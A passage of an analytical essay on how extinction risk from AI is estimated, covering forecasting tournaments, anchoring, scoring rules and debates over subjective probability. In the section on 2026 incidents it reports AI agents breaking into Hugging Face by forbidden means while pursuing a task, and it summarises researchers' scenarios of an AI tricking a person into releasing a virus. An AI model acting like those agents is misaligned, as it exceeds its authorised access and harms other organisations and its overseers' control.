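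Even a chain with good data can mislead, as titotal shows with an American election. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which works out at 1 in 64. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his estimate had been far too low. The most likely mistake, according to titotal, was treating the stages as independent, since a candidate strong enough to get through the early states could probably get through the later ones.

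Carlsmith's steps could be linked in the same way. If it turns out to be very hard to make AI do what its makers intend, failures are likely to be more serious as well as more common. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened allows for this in principle, but doing so is difficult because the forecaster has to imagine a world where they have happened and revise every later estimate to fit. Forecasters who dislike saying 95% about anything will also get a lower total the more steps they divide the same argument into.

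*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to make the last part of the chain more exact by treating extinction separately from existential catastrophe, the subject of Carlsmith's sixth step. It defines Q as the chance that humans avoid extinction if F, a specified dangerous process involving AI, occurs. The probability of extinction by that route is then P(F) × (1 − Q). If F has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 when Q is 99% and 1 in 10,000 when Q is 99.9%.

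The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters a great deal here, and nobody has a way to measure it. The paper also warns against reading Q as the chance of rebuilding civilisation, since a collapse could leave survivors. The formula is useful because it shows exactly where judgement is needed, but someone still has to make that judgement.

### Extending a trend from smaller events

The terrorism example described earlier begins with much better data than either of the other methods. The attack records follow a power law, which means that the chance of an attack killing at least x people is inversely proportional to some power of x. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, this is a straight line. If there are as many attacks in the next fifty years as in the period studied, titotal's 3 in a billion comes to roughly 1 in 4 trillion per attack.

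Making the line steeper by 0.43 over the seven powers of ten without data would lower that answer a thousandfold, because 0.43 × 7 is roughly 3 and 10³ is 1,000. According to titotal, the exponent that sets the slope varied by much more than that during the period studied, between 1.5 and 3. Lines with those two slopes, drawn from the same point at the edge of the data, would differ by a factor of about 30 billion where they reached the whole human population.

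The asteroid calculation also extends a pattern from common small events to rare large ones, but it is more trustworthy because physics gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. There is no comparable reason to expect the pattern in attacks that kill 10 or 100 people to hold for attacks that kill billions, which would need different weapons and probably different attackers.

Could the AI incidents of 2026 provide a starting point of this kind? In the best-known one, that summer, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face while trying to solve a problem inside OpenAI. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the incident as partly what people worried about AI have long feared.

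So far there is no way to calculate a frequency from such incidents. That would need a consistent way of counting, and it isn't obvious whether this was one event or 700. It would also need a denominator, such as the number of hours that similar agents had run without causing trouble. Outsiders mostly hear about the failures that companies or their victims disclose. Better reporting could fix both problems, and a rate of unauthorised break-ins per million hours of use would be useful. But the systems change every few months, so last year's rate might not be much use for predicting next year's. Nor could anyone extrapolate from a rate of break-ins to extinction, because the horizontal axis in the terrorism study is the number of deaths, and hacking a company's computers gives no deaths to plot.

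The incidents are clear evidence for one step in the chain, that AI systems would pursue a goal by forbidden means. This claim was partly speculative before an agent broke into another company on its own initiative. A forecaster might reasonably raise the probability of that step, though someone who already expected this behaviour has less reason to. In the illustration above, raising one step from 60% to 90% increases the total from 4.7% to 7%. The incidents hardly change the uncertainty about the last steps.

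Researchers who fear extinction have described how an AI could get from hacking to killing everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that it would be so easy. He points out that temperature, sequence and the order of assembly all have to be right, and that if a design alone were enough, developing drugs would be easy too. This is a good reason for a lower estimate, but Xing is talking about difficulties that today's biologists face, while Larsen and Soares are talking about a system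 more capable than any biologist, and we can't learn how much that difference matters by counting past incidents.

Experts have also estimated the chance of disasters less severe than extinction, and those figures are judgements too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, its 272 participants considered 24 risks from AI. They judged that 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, but rich countries have survived losses of that size many times.

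The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a much higher bar for catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. Such a catastrophe could still leave up to nine-tenths of humanity alive, so deriving an extinction risk from this figure requires another estimate of the kind Q represents.

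### Three methods for one hazard

There is better data on engineered pandemics than on AI, because people have long studied infectious disease and laboratories have had accidents. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who later led the work on the survival bound, used this data to make three separate estimates of the extinction risk. They based one on a survey of specialists, one on the rate of laboratory accidents with dangerous pathogens, and one on a power law extended from past attacks and wars.

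The survey figure is entirely judgement. The accident method starts with counts of recorded laboratory infections and escapes. It then needs the chance that an escaped germ starts a pandemic, for which there is a little evidence, and the chance that the pandemic kills everyone, for which there is none. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of people alive at the time. A germ would have to be at least 20 times as deadly overall to kill everyone, and it would have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated settlements. The power law has the problem described above, and there are fewer cases to fit because people have rarely used biological weapons.

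The three estimates are several orders of magnitude apart, and the survey gives the highest. The gap comes from what each method can take into account, not from a difference between optimists and pessimists, since the same researchers produced all three estimates for the same hazard. Accident and attack records describe germs that exist or have existed, while specialists can consider what someone might be able to make in thirty years. That makes the survey more relevant to the danger people worry about, but there is less evidence to check its estimates against.

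Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that the chance of an engineered germ killing everyone was extremely low, though they couldn't rule it out. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is much higher, partly because his category includes more than extinction. The rest of the difference depends on how much weight to give the record of old germs when judging the risk from new ones, which can't be determined from the accident data.

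## How far can expert estimates of these risks be trusted?

When judgement is the only source for a figure, researchers can at least choose the judges carefully, pay them for accuracy and have them debate each other. The Forecasting Research Institute did all three in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for engineered pandemics and puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers other numbers. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Normal Tech essay, call the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind up to that time.

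### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within roughly two years. The others were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and related subjects, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their forecasts after a discussion. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision. Finally, everyone saw other groups' forecasts and reasoning and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

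For questions that would be answered by 2024 or 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy. A prize for accuracy in 2100 wouldn't motivate anyone, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends for this purpose. Participants predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. The reasoning is that careful people get nearer to the truth when they put in more effort, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself. When researchers tested the method on questions that did get answers, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

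The main question about AI was how likely it was to cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by a given date. The table shows median answers for 2100. The AI figures are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor quote, and the others come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
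| Catastrophe from any cause (more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI row compares specialists in AI with all the superforecasters. Their medians differ by a factor of eight, but estimates vary much more within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1%, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to show on the report's chart. The experts' upper quartile was therefore at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. The outliers were even further apart, and titotal shows AI experts' answers for the next few years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

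The report's confidence intervals can mislead. A reader of the announcement noticed that the upper end of the interval for superforecasters' estimates of total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. Another commenter explained that the interval is for the median answer that superforecasters in general would give. As with the AI Impacts survey, a precise median does not show how uncertain the risk is.

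### Why the argument changed so little

The tournament's organisers hoped that experts and skilled forecasters would move towards agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the tournament's full report, describes large disagreements and minimal convergence. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

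A more interactive format might have produced more agreement. One participant commented under the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. According to a further comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

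The groups also had little evidence to argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor read their written reasons and found no quantitative models, especially of what would happen once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wiped out humanity by accident. A common argument for a low figure was that some people live in deserts, on small islands or in uncontacted tribes, and an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down. These points are reasonable, but it's hard to see how they support an estimate of 0.38% rather than 3% or 0.03%.

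In a follow-up study, the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. It also found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. This makes the dispute harder to settle, because if both camps expect much the same things over the next few years, events in those years won't show which is right.

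In the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered germs and nuclear war. This can be reasonable, since someone who thinks civilisation recovers badly from shocks should worry about all three. But it also suggests that each estimate depends partly on a general view of how fragile the world is, and less on the facts about the particular hazard than it appears to.

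### Percentages and odds

The most troubling result came from a survey of the public, whose estimates were close to the experts'. The institute asked 912 college graduates the same kind of question, and titotal reports that their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI.

The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different method. It gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning will kill a person, and then asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than before.

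titotal puts this down to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. In a well-known experiment, people who had watched a roulette wheel land on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People mostly meet "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and freak accidents, and the lightning example would have pushed them further that way. Percentages have the opposite effect. In everyday life they usually run from 1 to 100, and few people would think to write 0.00001%. titotal concludes that at least one set of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and possibly both.

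The estimate given as odds, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, is very probably too low. It works out at about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, while other hominin species disappeared at a rate of roughly 1 in a million a year, about a thousand times as often. We are more numerous and more widespread than they were, which could account for some of the gap, but the estimate also has to cover nuclear war, engineered germs and AI.

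No such check exists for the percentage answers, but many of the same members of the public probably used 1% to mean "very unlikely". Their median estimate of the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, a period more than three times as long. Someone who treats 1% as the smallest possible answer will overstate any risk that is really 1 in 10,000.

Going by the medians, AI accounted for a similar share of the total risk in both formats, 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. These respondents seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how the risk from AI compared with the total, but almost no sense of how large either was.

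The experiment doesn't show which change caused the difference, because the institute altered the format and added the examples at the same time. One commenter on the announcement expected the examples to matter more. He proposed a test that would show one group very rare events as percentages, such as a 0.00001% chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States, and another group fairly common events as odds, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

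It is also unclear how much of this carries over to the tournament. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the participants would be less affected, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker version would still matter. A critic in the same discussion imagined the experts' figures falling by four orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by three, which would turn the experts' 3% into about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000. The institute would have to put the odds question to both groups to find out whether the shift would be anything like that.

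### Would a track record expose a habit of overestimating?

People trust superforecasters because of their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these records wouldn't reveal a tendency to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a long series of events. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so he says 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a million. F is clearly better, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of having the higher score.

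How much worse G scores than F depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. On those events, G does worse than F by an average on the order of 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap is around 0.0001 on the logarithmic score and 0.000001 on the Brier score.

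Luck easily hides such a small difference in average scores, because scores vary a good deal from event to event. The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of events. Getting it well below 1 in 10,000 takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts, and getting it below 1 in a million takes about a trillion, so no one will ever have a long enough record.

Prizes do little to improve forecasts of rare events, because the Brier score barely penalizes misstating a very small probability. Someone who believes 50% and says 60% can expect to score 0.01 worse than if they had stated their real belief. Someone who believes 0.01% and says 1% can expect to score only about 0.0001 worse, even though their answer is a hundred times too high.

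The argument is correct, but those huge numbers come partly from how Narayanan and Kapoor set up the contest. F and G predict different events, so each one's luck on ordinary questions adds noise. If they answered the same questions, their scores would match on 99% of them, and that noise would cancel. Roughly a hundred thousand questions would then be enough on the logarithmic score.

A test made up only of very rare events needs far fewer questions. Suppose G answers 500 unrelated questions about events that each have a real chance of one in a million or less, and says 1% every time. If he were right, about five of the events should happen, and the chance of none happening would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Almost certainly none will happen, and it will be obvious that G overestimates rare events. Overestimates of this kind are hard to detect in the usual mixture of questions about elections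 and prices, but an organiser could find them with a test like this.

Detecting an overestimate takes ten times as many questions when the claimed probability is ten times smaller. The same test needs about 5,000 questions for a forecaster who always says 0.1%, and 50,000 for one who always says 0.01%. Even a very ambitious test would struggle to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 1 in 10,000 from one who should have said 1 in a million.

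The harder problem is whether the questions in such a test resemble extinction. An organiser would need many events with outcomes that will soon be known, such as freak weather, dam failures or the sudden death of a particular politician. Most of these have a past record that forecasters can look up. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the situation to someone who has called many elections correctly and then predicts that aliens will land within a year. His record with elections gives us no reason to expect aliens, and they think a good record on other questions likewise gives us no reason to believe a forecast of extinction from AI.

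Testing forecasters on rare events could therefore discredit their estimates more easily than support them. If a forecaster never gives a probability below 1%, that habit probably affects his figure for AI as well, and we should trust the figure less. If he does well, the test shows that he handles small probabilities sensibly, but not whether he understands what a very capable AI would do.

### What the first results show

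Some of the tournament's short-run questions now have known answers, and the clearest pattern is that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups did, and that superforecasters did so by a wider margin. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

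| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In each of the four cases, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These results are not independent, because all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. They are still moderate evidence that the experts understood the subject better.

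Over all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and there the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing before these results, said that anyone who gave the figures some weight should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that subject experts forecast less well. The tournament's data don't show that difference so far.

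The institute also found correlations close to zero between individuals' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk, so the most accurate did not lean towards either side on extinction. The tournament therefore does not support Véliz's suggestion that the lower figures for AI are probably nearer the truth because they come from people with good records.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other participants' answers, also favours the lower figures. People who scored better gave lower estimates for every catastrophic risk, which is a reason to lower the estimates if the method picks out good judges. But superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. The superforecasters'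 better scores may therefore reflect familiarity with their colleagues' opinions rather than better knowledge of the risks.

The results also show how little we can learn from a few years of forecasts about the rare events that matter most. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This could mean that forecasters overestimate the probability of rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. But a rule that predicts no change looks good every year until there is a catastrophe, and its record up to that point would be the same whether the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 or zero.

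The underestimate of AI progress matters for extinction estimates, since the superforecasters' figure was low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Someone who now thinks such systems are very likely by 2070 therefore has a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure about fourfold. It would still be well below the experts', because the two groups also disagree about what would happen once such AI arrived.

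### Pressures on the figures

Several influences, including selection, probably push estimates up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often go into AI research because they believe it will transform the world, and then work among others who believe the same. They add that in some circles, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This may explain some of the gap between the two groups' estimates, though it could also mean that people who study the arguments closely find them convincing.

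Anchoring may have affected the tournament too. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median of 3% is close to that. Superforecasters had access to the same list and settled on 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answers, although they might have gone lower without it.

titotal describes how a whole community can come to share an anchor. A prominent thinker writes a report on a new danger and guesses 5%. Others read it and stay close to 5%, partly out of deference, and newcomers then see a cluster of clever people who all say about 5%. If the first guess had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate opinion instead. Reciprocal scoring could make this worse in future tournaments. Now that the institute has published its medians, the easiest way to predict what others will say is to start from those.

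False humility can also make estimates too high. titotal imagines a friend called Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely a Yellowstone eruption is. Scientists put the chance at 1 in 14,000. Ed feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%, which is about 700 times too high. He assumes that an event he knows little about must be reasonably likely, but most things that we can imagine and know little about never happen.

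Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring rules is weaker. They note that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, and conclude that unsure forecasters will rationally report the higher end of their range. They add in a footnote that, more exactly, such a forecaster should report the mean of the probabilities that seem possible, though the median might better match what we mean by a true belief. Suppose that 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% seem equally plausible to you. The median is 0.1%, but given your beliefs, the event's probability is the mean, about 3.4%. In the same way, if you pick at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that never does, the chance of heads is 50%. Reporting the mean isn't a bias. The real worry is that the 10% may have been included only because of selection, anchoring or misplaced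 modesty.

Other influences push estimates down. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid thinking about frightening possibilities. titotal lists both tendencies alongside those that inflate estimates. Superforecasters, whose training encourages them to start from how often something has happened before, may be especially prone to underrate a technology that departs from past patterns. Their forecasts of AI progress are consistent with this.

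Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set these aside because they find them less persuasive and think the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting AI. That burden of proof may be a fair rule for deciding when a government can limit what people do, but it isn't a reason to think the estimates are too high. Anyone who wants to know how large the risk is has to consider that the estimates could be too low as well as too high.

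## Are a measured frequency and a degree of belief the same kind of number?

Even a forecaster who ignored other people's numbers, handled small probabilities well and had no stake in the answer would have no record of past cases behind her estimate of the risk from AI. Some critics think this makes her estimate a different kind of number from an eruption rate, and that nobody should compare the two.

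Masrani holds the strictest version of this view. He was attacking a paper in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are those on the very distant future. They imagine a donor called Shivani with $10,000 to give away. A malaria charity saves a life for about $3,500, so her money would save about three people. They then suppose that a billion dollars of well-aimed grants would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, and that a quadrillion people (10^15) are still to be born. Shivani's gift is a hundred-thousandth of that billion, so it would cut the risk by one in ten billion. Multiplied by a quadrillion lives, that comes to 100,000 people saved.

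Masrani, in *against longtermism*, objects that setting the malaria figure beside the AI figure is "not comparing like with like". The malaria figure comes from years of careful measurement, and the AI figure comes from assumed numbers. The arithmetic is the same, but he thinks the probabilities "represent knowledge in one case, but only ignorance in the other". He also shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In another of the paper's examples, Shivani saves 100 lives by giving the money to prevent a repressive world government. If the philosophers had assumed ten trillion future people instead of a quadrillion, she would have saved one life, and malaria would have been the better choice.

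He stated the general rule in the discussion under Masrani's Effective Altruism Forum post *A case against strong longtermism*. He said people should compare subjective probabilities only with each other, never with objective ones derived from data.

The rule clearly forbids comparing the survival bound with Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. Its implications for Ord's table are less clear, because his 1 in 10,000 for natural risks is also partly a judgement. Read strictly, the rule lets him compare that figure with his 1 in 10 for AI, since both are his own subjective estimates. But Masrani objects that one number has far more evidence behind it than the other, which is also true of Ord's two estimates.

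### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction a century earlier in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He reserved "risk" for cases where people know how the outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to be grouped this way.

Risk in Knight's sense is easy for a business to manage. If one house in 300 burns down each year, a company that insures 300,000 houses can expect about 1,000 fires. If the fires are independent, the actual number will rarely differ from that by more than about 60, so the company can add the cost to its premiums. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes Knight's claim that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all". But a manufacturer launching a product unlike anything on the market has no group of similar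 cases to average over.

Volcanic eruptions are a risk in this sense, because geologists can count them. Extinction from AI is an uncertainty. Natural extinction is in between, because researchers can count extinct mammals but have to judge how closely humans resemble them.

Knight suggested calling the two categories "objective" and "subjective" probability, the same words Masrani uses, but he didn't think the difference should always affect what people do. When someone faces a single case, he wrote, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". The person turns an opinion into odds and feels about them as they would about any other odds. Measurement helps the insurer because it can average losses over 300,000 houses. The owner of one house can't do that, even if they know the fire rate exactly.

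Knight qualified this by noting that most people make many decisions in a lifetime, so their mistakes partly cancel, and a sensible person rarely treats one decision as completely isolated. The only exception he allowed was a decision that puts someone's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction fits that exception better than any business venture, because no later decisions could make up for the loss. A government that compares asteroids with AI faces a single case each time. On Knight's reasoning, it should treat the measured probability and the judged one alike, provided it has settled on both.

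Later economists disagreed about whether to keep the distinction. Milton Friedman, whom Mises Wire quotes, thought it invalid because we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to everything that could happen. Ludwig von Mises thought it meaningless to apply the mathematics of probability to a single event, such as the presidential election of 1944. Friedman's point is mainly about describing behaviour. Even if everyone acts as though they had a probability for extinction from AI, those probabilities might be poor.

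### Outcomes that depend on future discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch object more radically that nobody can predict human affairs when the outcome depends on knowledge that people have yet to create. Deutsch argues that this rules out probabilities as well as definite predictions.

In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gave the interviewer Walker the example of a forecaster in 1900. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could produce energy, so the forecaster could not have included nuclear power in a prediction without already knowing the discovery. Even if someone had magically told him that nuclear power was coming, he might have predicted that people would burn much less coal and oil, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would have been wrong, because he couldn't have foreseen the environmental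 movement that turned many people against nuclear power.

Deutsch claims, in a sentence Zender quotes, that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will make a significant difference. Masrani makes the same point about the internet. People in 1200 couldn't have conceived of it, so they didn't think its invention unlikely.

Deutsch's argument seriously challenges any figure for AI. How dangerous AI becomes will depend on how future systems work and whether anyone finds a reliable way to control them, and both depend on research that nobody has done. If he is right, there is no true probability for 1 in 10 to estimate. The argument would not apply to eruption rates, because discoveries have little influence on when Yellowstone erupts.

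Popper tried to prove part of this. A commenter on Masrani's post reconstructs the proof, which comes from Popper's book *The Open Universe* and which Popper said he owed partly to a conversation with Alan Turing. It runs as follows:

1. Imagine a machine that can predict the state of any physical system exactly. It needs time to work, it has to write out its answer, and longer answers take longer.
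2. Build two identical copies, called Tell and Told. Ask Tell to predict the state that Told will be in at a certain moment, including anything Told has written by then. Give Told the same task about a third copy.
3. The two machines start in the same state and have the same task, so they stay in step. If Told finishes its answer by the deadline, so does Tell.
4. But Tell's answer has to describe Told, including Told's written answer. It must therefore be longer than Told's answer and take longer to write.
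5. Tell would have to finish at the same time as Told and also later, which is impossible.

Popper concludes that no predictor can know its own future knowledge before it arrives. The commenter points out that the proof concerns exact predictions of a machine's whole state and doesn't seem to rule out partial or probabilistic ones. If it did, he adds, it would also rule out predicting that the sun will still exist in a thousand years.

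The discussion under the post contains a better reason to doubt that the argument covers AI risk. A critic offered a counterexample to Popper. Before tossing a coin, he could predict that in a minute he had a 50% chance of knowing that it had landed heads. Masrani replied that this only predicts that he will have some knowledge, and that predicting that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics with general relativity is quite different from describing the theory that does it. But a forecaster of AI risk only needs the first sort of prediction. She has to judge how likely it is that someone will find a way to control very capable systems in time, without having to know the method. A patent office can similarly forecast how many applications it will get next year without being able to describe any of the inventions, but it has decades of past applications to go on, and nobody has a comparable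 record of attempts to control superhuman machines.

The forum user Max Daniel gave climate change as another example. Temperatures in 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture and politics, which all depend on things people haven't learned yet, but hardly anyone thinks this makes climate policy pointless. Popper, in a passage discussed on the forum, accepted that we can predict that certain developments will happen under certain conditions. Daniel thought climate and AI differed in degree and not in kind. A critic replied that scientists have already observed warming and can project it forward, while nobody has yet built the sort of AI that people fear. Daniel agreed that there was more data on climate.

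Deutsch's argument also doesn't neatly separate natural risk from technological risk. He told Walker that a prediction of the orbit of Mars is correct only if nothing intervenes, and the same is true of an asteroid. Whether one kills everybody this century depends partly on whether engineers learn to deflect it and whether survivors work out how to grow food under a darkened sky. On Deutsch's view, we could give a probability for asteroids arriving but not for their causing extinction.

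New knowledge will probably make asteroids less dangerous, so the risk if nobody learned anything more is a reasonable upper bound. In AI, the same research can produce both the danger and the defences, and nobody can say in advance which will come first. The AI estimate therefore depends more on unknown discoveries, which could raise or lower it substantially.

### How a chance becomes a belief

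The main argument that one scale can measure both figures comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who set out the Principal Principle in 1980. Under this principle, if you know the chance of an event and nothing else about how it will turn out, your degree of belief that it will happen should equal that chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads, unless they have seen how it landed.

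A person who accepts the 1 in 14,000 figure for Yellowstone should therefore have that degree of belief in an eruption, unless they have other information, such as a sudden rise in the ground. The eruption rate is a fact about the volcano, but when the person decides how much to spend on monitoring, they use their degree of belief. That belief is on the same scale as their belief about AI and follows the same rules of arithmetic.

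Lewis's principle answers Masrani's rule as he worded it. The principle converts the measured figure into a subjective probability, so anyone who uses the two figures in a decision is comparing two subjective probabilities. Someone who doesn't know the true chance can average the possible chances, weighted by how plausible each one seems. Getting a figure for natural extinction from the survival record requires this averaging and a prior.

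Lewis's principle explains how to get a belief from a known chance, but it can't turn a confident belief into a chance. It doesn't help someone choose a number for AI risk when they have no known chance to start from.

In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends judged probabilities. He describes a successful forecasting team called Samotsvety, and imagines it putting the chance that the US president will be impeached at 17%. That number isn't a measured frequency, but it has useful properties that 38% would lack. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, the figure goes up and down sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would make more money than one who guessed. Alexander can't see why anyone would refuse to call this the chance of impeachment. For readers who insist that it's a different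 kind of thing, he offers the word "shmrobability" and asks them to treat it exactly like a probability.

Alexander's argument is convincing for impeachments. It is much weaker when he uses the same joke word for his own 20% chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. The 17% deserved its name because people could check forecasts like it against events, but the 20% has never passed such a check. He accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics, but still thinks a number is the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion.

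### Three coins

Alexander uses an example to show that a probability doesn't need to reflect how much a person knows. He asks for the chance of heads in three cases. The first coin is fair. The second is probably biased, but you don't know towards which side. The third may be a die, a roulette wheel or a presidential election instead of a coin, and someone has sorted its results into two groups and called one of them "heads" without telling you which. The answer is 50% every time, though you know a great deal about the first case and almost nothing about the last.

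He compares this with ordinary speech. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, the answer is no, and dozens of excellent studies support it. If someone asks whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, the answer is also no, because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be strange if it were true. The same word expresses two very different amounts of evidence, and people who want to know how much there is can ask.

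Alexander is right about a single bet that has to be made immediately, because the chance of calling the next result correctly is the same in all three cases. The cases differ once there is new evidence. Suppose the second coin favours one side by three to one, and that in the third case every chance of heads from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. The table shows how confident you should be that the next result will be heads.

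| | Before any evidence | After one head | After ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin biased in an unknown direction | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Barely understood process | 50% | 67% | 92% |

Ten heads in a row should hardly affect someone who has good reason to think that the first coin is fair. Even if they initially saw a one-in-a-million chance that both its sides were heads, they would now give the next toss only a 50.05% chance of landing heads. In the third case, the same ten results take a person from complete indecision to near certainty.

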